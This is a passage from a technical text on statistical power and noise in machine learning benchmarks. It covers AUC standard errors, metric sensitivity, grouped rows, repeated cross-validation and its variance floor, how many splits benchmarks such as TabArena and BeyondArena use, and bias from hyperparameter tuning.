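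$$m = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{s_A + s_B - \delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of this formula for any score averaged over test items. With 10% disagreement, detecting a 1-point gap requires about 7,800 test rows, a 2-point gap about 2,000 and a 5-point gap about 300. Without pairing, when each method has its own test set, detecting a 1-point gap would require about 20,000 rows per method.

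A simulation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives similar figures. The two simulated classifiers differed by 2 points in accuracy and disagreed on 10% of items. They were compared with McNemar's test, which uses only the items where the classifiers disagree. The test's power was about 25% with 500 test items and almost 80% with 2,000.

Low power also distorts the significant results. With 500 rows in this example, a measured gap has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant. The true gap is 2 points, so every significant result exaggerates it, and a paper that reports only its significant wins will overstate their size.

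### Few positives

Accuracy depends on the total number of test rows, but ROC AUC depends on the number in each class. It is an average over positive-negative pairs, and these pairs are not independent because each row appears in many of them. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out the standard error for radiology, where doctors compare ways of reading scans. For a true AUC of $A$, with $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives,

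$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+ \, n_-}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both score above the same random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Both depend on how the scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil recommend $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$, which are exact for one family of distributions. They found that other distributions give nearly the same standard error.

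In the running example of 600 patients, each test fold has 20 patients who relapsed and 180 who did not. At an AUC of 0.85, $Q_1$ is 0.739 and $Q_2$ is 0.781, so the standard error is 0.055 and the 95% margin of error is about 0.11. A test set of the same size with 100 patients of each kind has a standard error of only 0.028.

Adding more negatives would hardly help, because with only 20 positives the standard error would still be 0.054 even with unlimited negatives. Adding 20 more positives would cut it to 0.040. When one class is rare, the number of examples in that class is therefore a better measure of the test set's size than the total number of rows.

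Pairing helps here too. In a follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), Hanley and McNeil showed how to account for the correlation $\rho$ between two AUCs measured on the same patients. If both have the same standard error, the gap between them has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, the standard error of the difference between two methods' scores is 0.035 on one fold of the running example. A method that is truly better by 0.02 would then come second about 28% of the time.

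Some published comparisons have used far fewer cases. *Validating the Validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2019) reanalysed a study of about 1,300 laboratory tests, called assays. The study had found deep learning significantly better than older methods at predicting which chemical compounds are active in these assays. The reanalysis described each compound by a fixed set of columns and focused on a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that looks for the widest gap between two classes.

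On one small assay, the three test folds contained 3, 1 and 6 inactive compounds. The SVM's average AUC was 0.67 and the network's was 0.57, but on the first fold the 95% interval for the network's AUC ran from 0.035 to 0.94. On a much larger assay the SVM led by only 0.029, but relative to the variation between folds, that lead was about eight times as large as the 0.10 lead on the small assay.

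Another assay had a fold with two active compounds and one inactive. The AUC on such a fold can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and under random guessing it has a standard deviation of 0.41. The network scored 0 on this fold, which counted as much towards its average as a fold with 36 compounds. Robinson and colleagues found that the network and the SVM performed almost identically on large assays, while the gap between them varied erratically on small ones.

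### What stratified splitting can fix

Without stratification by class, the folds in the running example would average 20 positives, but a fold could easily have 13 or 27. The standard error of its AUC would be about 0.068 with 13 positives and 0.048 with 27. The problem is worse in smaller datasets. If 150 rows include only six positives, an unstratified 3-fold split has about a 25% chance of leaving at least one fold with no positives, which makes that fold's AUC undefined. Stratification would put two positives in each fold.

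Two positives per fold are still very few. Stratification equalises the counts across folds but adds no patients, so whether those two are easy or hard cases remains a matter of chance. It also balances only the label, so one fold can still get most of the older patients or the unusual cases.

Grouping makes stratification harder. A split grouped by hospital can't give every fold the same share of positives if most of the positives come from one hospital. For the assays that Robinson and colleagues examined, the original study kept similar compounds in the same fold, which prevented leakage but made the folds very uneven in size and class balance.

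### Metrics that a single row can dominate

A metric ranks two methods reliably when the gap between them is large relative to that gap's standard error. A larger standard error alone doesn't make a metric worse, because standard errors in different units are not comparable. Accuracy is crude because it ignores how confident each prediction was. AUC uses the whole ordering of the rows, so it can separate methods that tie on accuracy. Both metrics limit the influence of any one row. With 200 test rows, one row can change accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points, and with 20 positives, one positive can change AUC by at most 0.05.

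With log-loss, there is no limit to how much a single row can affect the comparison between two methods. Suppose one method gives a row's true class a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.3. Their losses on that row are 6.9 and 1.2, which shifts the difference between their average losses on a 200-row test set by 0.029.

Overconfident models also have noisier scores. Take a model that is right with probability $p$ and always gives its chosen class, one of two, the probability $q$. The standard deviation of its loss on one row is

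$$\ln\!\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

If a model assigns 85% probability to each class it predicts and is right 85% of the time, its average log-loss over 200 rows has a standard error of 0.044. If it assigns 99% instead, with the same predicted classes and therefore the same accuracy, the standard error rises to 0.116. Calibrating the probabilities can therefore make a ranking by log-loss less noisy as well as fairer.

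For RMSE, the noise depends on how often very large errors occur. Kurtosis, written $\kappa$, measures this. It is the average fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their average square. For a reasonably large test set,

$$\frac{\text{SE}(\text{RMSE})}{\text{RMSE}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\kappa - 1}{4m}}.$$

With 200 rows, normally distributed errors ($\kappa = 3$) give a standard error of 5% of the RMSE, and a heavier-tailed distribution with $\kappa = 9$ gives 10%. For some very heavy tails, $\kappa$ is infinite and the formula fails. The standard error computed from a sample may then look small because the sample contains no extreme row.

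A single expensive house in a test set can reverse a ranking by RMSE. Suppose the test set has 199 ordinary houses and one mansion. Method A is off by \$50,000 on each ordinary house and by \$2 million on the mansion, while method B is off by \$60,000 and \$1.9 million. A's RMSE is about \$150,000 and B's is about \$147,000, so B ranks first even though its error is 20% larger on every house except the mansion.

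That ranking is right if an error of \$2 million really is 1,600 times as bad as one of \$50,000. Otherwise the experimenter can train and score the methods on the logarithm of the price, or use the mean absolute error, which does not square the errors. Either choice changes what the comparison measures, so the experimenter should base it on the application and make it before anyone sees the results.

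### Rows that come from the same group

All these formulas assume independent test rows. Ten visits by one patient are not independent, because a model that fails on the first visit will probably fail on the others. Suppose each row's score has variance $\sigma^2$, every group has $g$ rows, and scores within a group have correlation $r$. The sum over one group has $g$ variances and $g(g-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each, so its variance is

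$$g\sigma^2\,\big[1 + (g-1)\,r\big].$$

If the rows were independent, it would be $g\sigma^2$. The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of rows by it gives the effective sample size.

If 200 test rows come from 20 patients with 10 rows each and $r = 0.5$, the design effect is 5.5, and the rows give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The 95% margin of error for a model with 85% accuracy grows from 4.9 points to 11.6. Collecting 100 rows from each of the same 20 patients would give 2,000 rows but raise the effective sample size only to about 40. Collecting 200 rows from 40 patients, five from each, would raise it to about 67.

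Miller measured this effect on language-model tests with several questions about each text. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test, which implies a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made the standard error only 1.1 times as large. Because the effect varies this much between tests, experimenters have to estimate the dependence from the data.

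For a comparison, the relevant correlation is that of the paired differences. If both methods fail on the same difficult patients, their scores may be strongly correlated within patients while the differences between them are not. Miller's formula works directly with $D_{ic}$, the difference on row $i$ of group $c$:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (D_{ic} - \bar D)\Big)^2},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average difference over all $m$ rows. If one method does unusually well on a whole group, the deviations in that group add up before squaring and the standard error grows. Unlike the design effect, this formula does not need groups of equal size. It also copes with groups whose rows are correlated to different degrees, an advantage that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out over models that use a single correlation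 for all of them.

Temporal test sets can have the same problem on a larger scale. All loans from one quarter share the same economy, so a test set drawn from that quarter is in a sense one group. If this creates a correlation of just 0.01 between rows, 10,000 loans carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. Estimating this correlation requires data from several quarters.

### The apparent best of many equal methods

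Most benchmarks compare more than two methods, and the top score among many is usually inflated by luck. Suppose ten methods are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score will exceed the average of the ten by about 1.5 standard errors. For methods with 85% accuracy and 200 test rows, this gap is 3.9 percentage points. With 50 methods, it grows to about 2.25 standard errors.

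Methods tested on the same rows do not have independent errors. An easy test set lifts all of them, which leaves their order unchanged. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the leader's expected advantage shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For equally accurate methods that disagree on a share $s$ of rows,

$$1 - \rho = \frac{s}{2p(1-p)}.$$

At 85% accuracy and 10% disagreement, $\rho$ is about 0.61 and the lead over the average falls from 3.9 points to 2.4. The leader would still beat the runner-up by about 0.85 points on average, a margin that many papers would report as an improvement.

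Some methods resemble each other more than others, and this affects their chances of winning by luck. Suppose nine boosted-tree variants make almost identical errors, while one neural network is equally accurate but makes different errors. The network will usually come either first or last, so it has close to a 50% chance of first place instead of 10%. A new kind of method may therefore top a small benchmark just because its errors differ from the others'.

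Varoquaux demonstrated the effect of selection with almost 50 standard ways of analysing brain scans. He reversed the labels in every second scanning session, so the expected accuracy was 50%. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the best score was 57%, and with four it was 71%. Selection does not explain the whole increase, because the average score also varied between subsets of the data.

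### Measured instability

Keeping the trained models fixed and varying only the test items isolates the effect of test-set size. *PubTables-v2* (2025) does this for models that extract tables from documents, a different task from predicting labels. It draws 1,000 random samples at each of several smaller sizes from a full test set of 7,680 items. With 63 items, about 90% of all pairs of models kept the order they had on the full set. For models next to each other in the ranking, the figure was 67%, and fewer than 1% of the samples reproduced the complete ranking. High average agreement can therefore hide that comparisons between the closest models are not much better than chance.

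Recent work on small regression datasets has mostly measured the other source of chance, which is the choice of training rows. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six deep learning methods for estimating predictive uncertainty, all using the same small MLP. For each training size, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each one, and scored the results on one fixed test set per dataset.

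Their main metric was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted distribution with the observed value and equals the absolute error if the prediction is a single number. They estimated the probability that one method has a lower (better) average CRPS than another. The table gives this probability for Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of a network switched off, against deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks.

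| Dataset | Test rows | 30 training rows | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 360 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy | 230 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete | 309 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Kin8nm | 2,458 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht | 93 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On Energy, the probabilities near 1 and 0 suggest that the order of the methods changes as the training set grows, so not all of this instability is noise. Dropout had the better average with 50 training rows (0.139 against 0.164), and the ensemble was slightly better with 200 (0.090 against 0.095). On Concrete with 200 rows, the comparison was undecided because the methods were practically tied, with averages of 0.423 and 0.422.

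On the synthetic data with 50 training rows, Zhan and colleagues were almost certain that dropout is better on average, but they estimated only a 72% probability that a single experiment with a new training set would show it ahead. It took 200 training rows to reach 80%. These probabilities include any result that puts dropout ahead, even if the difference is not significant.

These probabilities don't account for chance in the choice of test rows, because every run used the same ones. A different test set of 93 yachts might have favoured dropout. The training sets also overlapped. On Concrete, any two draws of 500 rows from the 721 available had about 69% of their rows in common. Both facts make the results look more certain than they are. The study included no tree models, foundation models or classification tasks, so it can't show how often rankings on a benchmark like TabArena would change.

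Zhan and colleagues recommend CRPS over negative log-likelihood (the equivalent of log-loss for continuous values) because CRPS varied less between training sets. One method made such overconfident predictions that its negative log-likelihood exceeded a million. However, a steadier metric does not always separate methods better. On the synthetic data with 50 training rows, the gap between dropout and the ensemble, relative to the variation between training sets, was about three times as large in negative log-likelihood as in CRPS.

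Tabular foundation models are also sensitive to the choice of training rows. *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (2026) reports results for TabPFN on 15 datasets, with 20 random training sets of each size. On datasets where the model had room to improve, the standard deviation of the AUC was about 6–18% of its mean with 16 training rows and 1–4% at the largest size, usually 256 rows. Because TabPFN was the only model tested, the results do not show whether other models' scores would have risen and fallen with the same training sets.

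Rankings can be more stable on small training sets than on large ones. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) tested three deep networks that produce synthetic tables. The researchers had predicted an unstable order at small sizes, but Kendall's tau between the rankings at 200 and 500 rows was 0.917, compared with 0.667 between 10,000 and 20,000 rows. They suggest that all three networks did badly in the same way on little data and that their differences emerged only with more. The comparison between the best network and the best trivial baseline, however, was least clear on the smallest tables, and from 2,000 rows upward the baseline won on every dataset.

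## Repeating the split, and how many repeats help

An experimenter with data on 600 patients can't enlarge the test set without shrinking the training set. The usual remedy is to split the same patients many times, train and score the methods on every split, and average the results.

The three folds in the running example make up one round of 3-fold cross-validation, which tests every patient once. Repeated 3-fold cross-validation reshuffles the patients and cuts three new folds for each further round. Ten rounds make 30 outer splits, which put each patient in 10 test sets and 20 training sets. On every split, the experimenter trains all the methods from scratch and scores them on the same test rows. For any two methods, the average of the 30 paired differences in score estimates the gap between them.

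A similar method, Monte Carlo cross-validation, draws each test set at random, independently of the earlier ones. Researchers can stop after any number of splits, but by chance some patients appear in more test sets than others.

### What changes from one run to the next

Each new split changes both the test rows and the training rows. Training a neural network also involves random starting weights and a random order of the training rows, and tuning often tries settings at random. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each of these contributes to the variation in results. It used two image tasks, two text tasks and one task closer to tabular data, where a small MLP predicts whether a protein fragment binds to an immune molecule.

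They varied one source of chance at a time and held the others fixed. For the data, the starting weights and the row order, they trained each model 200 times. To vary the data, they drew a training set from the dataset with replacement (bootstrapping) and tested on the rows that weren't drawn. For tuning, they ran each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 settings per search.

The choice of data produced the most variance. The starting weights and the order of the training rows each generally produced less than half as much. Tuning produced about as much as the starting weights on average. These contributions overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

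Bootstrapping changes the training and test rows together, so this experiment can't fully separate their effects. But on the three classification tasks, the spread was close to what the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$ predicts from test set size alone, so the test rows were probably its main source. The study didn't include boosted trees or foundation models, for which the relative effects of training and test rows may differ.

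### Why more seeds cannot replace more splits

Many deep learning papers keep one split, retrain each method with several random seeds and report the standard deviation of the scores. Rubachev and colleagues did this with 15 seeds. This standard deviation measures how much the score varies because of randomness in training. It doesn't capture the effect of which rows are used for training and testing, because these are the same in every run.

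Eve and colleagues divide the scoring error on a fixed split into two parts. One part changes with the seed, because each run gets different test rows wrong. The other is the same in all runs, because some test sets are easier than others for a given method. Retraining averages out only the first part, so it doesn't help for a method with no random steps.

Suppose the paired difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.03 in ROC AUC when both the seeds and the rows vary, and seeds account for a fifth of the variance. The seeds then contribute a standard deviation of 0.013 and the rows 0.027. With 15 seeds on one split, the standard error calculated from the seeds is $0.013/\sqrt{15}$, or about 0.0035. The actual standard error is still about 0.027, almost eight times as large.

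Bouthillier and colleagues also measured how much precision an experimenter loses by varying only some of the sources of variation. They compared averages of up to 100 runs with an ideal procedure that varies every source and retunes on each run.

| What changes between runs | Ideal runs that give the same precision |
| --- | --- |
| Starting weights only | At most about 2 |
| Data only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
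| Everything except the tuned settings | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

Averaging over runs cannot remove the chance effect of anything held fixed across them. It therefore makes sense to use a new seed and a new inner split with every outer split, which requires no extra runs. TabArena tries the same 200 random settings for a method on every split, so its repeats do not show how the results would change with another 200.

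Bouthillier and colleagues defined the correct answer as the average over all possible splits of the dataset in hand. 100 runs of the ideal procedure estimate that average very precisely, but the definition doesn't count the luck of which rows are in the dataset as an error.

### The variance floor

That luck sets a lower limit on the error, however often the experimenter repeats the split. Let $d_1, \dots, d_J$ be the paired differences on $J$ splits. Each has standard deviation $s$, and any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum contains $J$ variances of $s^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the average:

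$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{J s^2 + J(J-1)\,r s^2}{J^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{J}\right).$$

Only the second term shrinks as $J$ grows. The standard error can never fall below $s\sqrt{r}$.

The correlation comes mostly from rows that two test sets have in common. If each test set is a random share $t$ of the dataset, any two of them have about a share $t$ of their rows in common. Let $c$ be the correlation between the differences that two splits give on the same row. If results on different rows are independent, then

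$$r = t\,c.$$

When retraining doesn't change which rows each method gets right, $c = 1$ and $r = t$, which is 1/3 for three folds. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio suggested $r = t$ as a general approximation in 2003. When the trained models vary more, $c$ is smaller and repeats help more.

The next table uses $s = 0.03$, close to the 0.035 calculated earlier for one test fold of 200 patients. It also gives the chance that the worse method has the higher average when the true gap is 0.02.

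| Splits | Standard error, $r = 1/3$ | Wrong order | Standard error, $r = 1/6$ | Wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.030 | 25% | 0.030 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 19% | 0.020 | 16% |
| 9 | 0.019 | 15% | 0.015 | 10% |
| 30 | 0.018 | 13% | 0.013 | 7% |
| 60 | 0.018 | 13% | 0.013 | 6% |
| Unlimited | 0.017 | 12% | 0.012 | 5% |

The first few splits help most. At $r = 1/3$, going from 30 splits to 60 lowers the standard error only from 0.0179 to 0.0176.

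These figures are for independently drawn test sets. The three folds of one repeat share no test rows, so a complete round of 3-fold cross-validation does somewhat better than three independent splits. If $c = 1$ and the overlap between training sets has no effect, a single round already reaches the floor of 0.017. Experimenters should therefore always finish a round before stopping.

With $r = 1/3$, the floor is $s/\sqrt{3}$, the error of a single test on all 600 patients. Repeating the split allows every patient to serve as a test case, but it adds no patients. If the 60 patients who relapsed happen to include many for whom method A predicts well, averaging over the 30 splits doesn't remove A's advantage, because every split draws on the same 60.

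Collecting new data lowers the floor on the standard error. With 1,200 patients from the same population, $s$ would fall to about 0.021. At $r = 1/3$, three splits would then give a standard error of 0.016, lower than any number of splits of the original 600 patients could reach.

Ignoring the correlation makes repeated results look much more certain than they are. Dividing 0.03 by $\sqrt{30}$ gives a standard error of 0.0055, less than a third of the correct 0.018. With enough repeats, this calculation would make almost any gap look significant, so tests on repeated splits need to correct for the correlation.

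### Measured gains from repeating

Eve and colleagues measured how quickly the benefit levels off. Their measure, sample gain, is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to match the precision of an average over several splits. They ran up to 200 splits of a simulated regression task, with 1,000 training rows and a fifth of the data in each test set.

After 200 splits, the sample gain was 4.8 for ridge regression (a linear model) and 4.9 for ExtraTrees (an average of many randomised trees). It was about 10 for a small MLP and 15 for a linear model on random features redrawn for every fit. By the formula above, the gain can't exceed $1/r = 1/(tc)$. With $t = 1/5$, that limit is 5 for $c = 1$, 10 for $c = 1/2$ and 15 for $c = 1/3$. These results fit the idea that repeats help most when retraining changes a model's errors.

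The sample gain covers only the chance error in scoring the trained models, but differences in how good those models really are also contribute to $s$. The real-data experiments used medical images and written reviews, and the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits. None of the data was tabular, so these numbers are a guide to the general pattern, not to the exact number of repeats a tabular dataset needs.

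An experimenter can estimate $r$ from the first few splits. For each pair of splits, they calculate the correlation between the two models' losses on the rows that both splits held out. Averaging these correlations and multiplying by the test fraction gives what Eve and colleagues call the redundancy. If it is high, further splits will add little.

Across 36 combinations of network, training size and metric on the medical images, the redundancy after three splits had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the sample gain. Each of those points was averaged over several runs. The correlation was −0.65 in a separate simulation that used single runs, as an experimenter would. The method works for accuracy, log-loss and squared error, but not for ROC AUC, which has no separate value for each row.

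A comparison of two methods depends on the difference between their losses on each row. Rows that are hard for both methods largely cancel out, so $c$ may be lower for these differences than for either method's own losses. Repeats could then help a comparison more than they help a single score, but Eve and colleagues did not measure this.

Averaging over splits can also reverse the ranking that most single splits give. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews at a time. XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher, but it sometimes failed to learn at all, which pulled its mean slightly below BERT's. BERT ranked first in 24% of runs with a single split and in 56% of runs that averaged 20 splits.

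The way a benchmark combines results across splits can affect the ranking. Counting each split as a separate match favours a method that wins most of them, even if it fails badly on the rest. Averaging the scores before comparing the methods penalises those failures. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the user could notice a failed training run and repeat it.

### How many splits benchmarks use

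Erickson and colleagues compared TabArena's design with 13 earlier benchmarks. Besides the studies already discussed, these include two collections from the OpenML repository, one by Bischl and colleagues and one by Fischer and colleagues, and Gijsbers and colleagues' test of automated machine learning systems. They also include Kohli and colleagues' work on how the choice of datasets affects benchmarks, an earlier study by Tschalzev and colleagues, Holzmüller and colleagues' paper introducing RealMLP, Ye and colleagues' comparison on 300 datasets, and Salinas and Erickson's TabRepo, a store of model results.

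| Benchmark | Year | Datasets | Outer splits per dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bischl and colleagues | 2021 | 72 | 10 |
| Gorishniy and colleagues | 2021 | 11 | 1 |
| Shwartz-Ziv and Armon | 2022 | 11 | 1 or 3 |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | 2022 | 47 | 1, 2, 3 or 5 |
| McElfresh and colleagues | 2023 | 196 | 10 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 2023 | 35 | 1, 10 or 100 |
| Gijsbers and colleagues | 2024 | 104 | 10 |
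| Kohli and colleagues | 2024 | 187 | 1 |
| Tschalzev and colleagues | 2024 | 10 | 1 |
| Holzmüller and colleagues | 2024 | 118 | 10 |
| Ye and colleagues | 2024 | 300 | 1 |
| Rubachev and colleagues | 2024 | 8 | 1 |
| Salinas and Erickson | 2024 | 200 | 3 |
| TabArena | 2025 | 51 | 9 or 30 |

Five of the 13 earlier benchmarks used a single split for every dataset, and four of them date from 2024. Three more used a single split for some datasets. A single split does little harm when the test set has 100,000 independent rows, but with 200 rows the order of two similar methods may be mostly luck.

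Some newer benchmarks still run one round of cross-validation. *ScoringBench* (2026) uses five folds, one repeat and a fixed random seed by default, though users can ask for more repeats. A fixed seed lets other researchers reproduce the splits exactly, including any luck in how the data was divided.

TabArena repeats 3-fold cross-validation ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones. That makes 30 splits for each of 17 datasets and 9 splits for each of the other 34. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a total of 816 combinations of dataset and split, compared with 153 for the first repeat alone.

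BeyondArena sets the number by the size of the training set. For random and grouped splits, *Beyond IID* gives these rules:

| Training rows | Repeats of 3-fold cross-validation | Outer splits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 500 | 20 | 60 |
| 500 to 2,500 | 10 | 30 |
| 2,500 to 250,000 | 3 | 9 |
| More than 250,000 | 1 | 3 |

Datasets with more than 1.25 million rows get a single split, with a million rows for training and 250,000 for testing. Small datasets get the most repeats because their results are the noisiest and their models take the least compute to train. The dataset of 600 patients, with 400 in each training set, would get 60 splits. Even with the extra repeats, the floor remains highest on the smallest datasets.

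### Fewer splits: TabArena-Lite and BeyondArena-Core

Researchers who don't have the compute to run every split can run part of a benchmark. TabArena-Lite uses one outer split for each of the 51 datasets, and Erickson and colleagues found that its leaderboard resembles the full one. Purucker and colleagues found that on individual datasets in BeyondArena, the results from one split often don't resemble the full results, and they built BeyondArena-Core to choose a suitable number of splits for each dataset.

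The calculation uses existing results, ranking the methods by their error on each split of a dataset. Purucker and colleagues compared these rankings for every pair of splits using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A dataset with 30 splits gives a 30-by-30 table of correlations, called the split-similarity matrix. Its average, excluding the diagonal where each split is compared with itself, is $\rho$.

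A high $\rho$ means that one split gives much the same ranking as another, so a few are enough. To find out how many, Purucker and colleagues used the Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing. It treats each split's result as a stable part, with a share $\rho$ of the variance, plus independent noise. Averaging $k$ splits divides the variance of the noise by $k$, so the stable share of the average is

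$$\Phi = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

Solving for $k$ gives the number of splits needed for a target $\Phi$:

$$k = \frac{\Phi\,(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-\Phi)}.$$

The result is rounded up and capped at the number of splits the dataset has. BeyondArena-Core sets $\Phi = 0.8$, which simplifies the formula to $k = 4(1-\rho)/\rho$. A dataset with $\rho = 0.4$ needs 6 splits, and one with $\rho = 0.1$ needs 36. If the second dataset has only 30 splits, Core uses all 30.

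Purucker and colleagues then measured how using fewer splits changes a method's win rate, the share of its comparisons with other methods that it wins. With only one split per dataset, the average win rate over the whole benchmark shifted by less than one percentage point, but on several individual datasets win rates shifted by more than 20 points, close to what random rankings would give. With Core, the average shift stayed below 10 points on every dataset.

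*Beyond IID* reports that the full benchmark takes nine times as much compute as one split per dataset and five times as much as Core. Core's win rates on individual datasets were 2.3 times as stable as those from one split. Purucker and colleagues recommend Core for claims about particular datasets and consider one split sufficient for an overall ranking.

One split per dataset is enough for the overall average because luck on different datasets largely cancels out. If chance typically moves a method's win rate by 10 points independently on each of 142 datasets, it typically moves the average by only $10/\sqrt{142}$, or about 0.8 points, though the win rate on any single dataset is still typically off by 10.

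This conflicts with one use that Erickson and colleagues propose for TabArena-Lite. They consider a new model worth publishing if it outperforms the others on at least one dataset. But suppose a new model is as good as the 16 models TabArena launched with, and chance decides the winner on each dataset. The new model then has a 95% probability of coming first on at least one of the 51 datasets. A single win on one split is very weak evidence, and a researcher who finds one should rerun that dataset with all its splits.

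Core has limits too. The correlation $\rho$ covers all the methods, so weak ones that finish near the bottom on every split can make it high even when the order of the best few keeps changing. A new method may also vary more between splits than the methods used to set the budget.

The target $\Phi = 0.8$ also does not account for the variance floor. If the dataset's rows happen to favour one method, that method does well on most splits, and the calculation counts its advantage as part of the stable ranking. Core approximates the result of running all the splits, but that result may be wrong for new patients.

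### The cost of repeating

Every outer split repeats the whole tuning procedure, so the number of fits grows quickly. In the running example, a method with 25 candidate settings needs 625 fits on one outer split, so sixty splits need 37,500 fits for one method on one small dataset. TabArena's launch experiments took about 15 years of sequential computing time, and BeyondArena's took about 16 years and cost roughly \$50,000.

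Even a single round of cross-validation can take a lot of computation. Zabërgja, Kadra and Grabocka (2024), in *Tabular Data*, used 10 outer folds on 68 datasets, with up to 100 settings per method and nine inner folds for each setting. That comes to about 600,000 evaluations per method and more than 4 million for all seven methods.

Tuning once and reusing the chosen settings on every split saves the most computation. Bouthillier and colleagues tested this as the "everything except the tuned settings" procedure. A hundred runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours with fresh tuning each time. For the 600 patients, the number of fits would fall from 37,500 to about 2,100.

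On small datasets, reusing the settings tuned on the first split leaks test labels. The 400 patients used for tuning will appear in later test sets, so their labels have already influenced the settings. A method that benefits more from tuning may gain more from this leak. Reducing the number of outer splits from 60 to 9 and tuning afresh on each would avoid the leak. At $r = 1/3$, this would raise the standard error only from 0.018 to 0.019.

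### Repeats for temporal and grouped data

An experimenter can reshuffle patients between the training and test sets as often as resources allow, but can repeat a temporal split only by moving the test period back. BeyondArena aims to repeat a temporal split as many times as a random split of the same size, but may manage fewer repeats because it requires at least half the data for training.

If rows are spread evenly over $T$ years and each test period lasts $h$ years, this minimum allows at most $T/(2h)$ splits. That limit was six for the bank with three years of data and quarterly tests, but it is only two for a bank that has four years of data and retrains its model once a year.

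Shorter test periods would allow more splits but would no longer match how the bank uses the model. Neighbouring months also tend to have similar economic conditions, so twelve monthly tests may contain little more information than four quarterly ones. Extra seeds show how much results vary between training runs but add no new test periods.

One advantage of temporal repeats over random ones is that their test periods do not overlap. Testing on each of six quarters can show that one method does better in a downturn and another in a boom, whereas random splits mix the quarters. However, the older temporal splits have smaller training sets, so a method that does well with little data may look better in the average over splits than on the latest and most realistic one.

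The number of groups limits how many different splits grouped data allows. For example, there are only 15 ways to divide five hospitals into two folds of two hospitals and one fold of one. After those 15, further repeats can change only the random steps in training. All 15 splits use the same five hospitals, so their average can't show how the methods would compare at a sixth hospital unlike them. Finding that out requires data from more hospitals.

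## Tuning the methods without distorting the comparison

Each outer split has its own search for good settings, which scores them on even fewer rows than the final test uses. In the running example, each training set has 400 patients, 40 of whom relapsed. If the experimenter holds out one fifth of the training set for validation, the search scores each candidate setting on 80 patients, 8 of whom relapsed. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a ROC AUC of 0.85 on such a set has a standard error of 0.087.

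### Why the winning setting is partly lucky

Suppose a method has $k$ candidate settings. Their true AUCs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and validation adds a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The setting with the best validation score then appears to beat the average setting by $m_k\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, but its true advantage is only

$$m_k\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

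Here $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, which is about 1.97 for 25 settings and 2.75 for 200. The rest of the apparent advantage is due to chance.

Because all the settings are scored on the same 80 patients, they share some of the error, and only the rest affects the choice. If the scores of any two settings have a correlation of 0.8, the rest has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.087\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.039. With $\tau = 0.01$ and 25 settings, the winner scores 0.079 above average on the validation data, but its true advantage is only 0.005. The truly best setting would have an advantage of 0.020. If each of the five parts serves as validation data in turn, $\sigma$ falls to about 0.017 and the winner's true advantage doubles to 0.010.

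Tuning can therefore leave a method worse off than its default. Developers pick defaults that work well on many datasets, so the default is often better than a random configuration from the search space. If the default is better by 0.01, tuning on the single validation set leaves the method about 0.005 worse than its default, and tuning with 5-fold cross-validation only matches the default.

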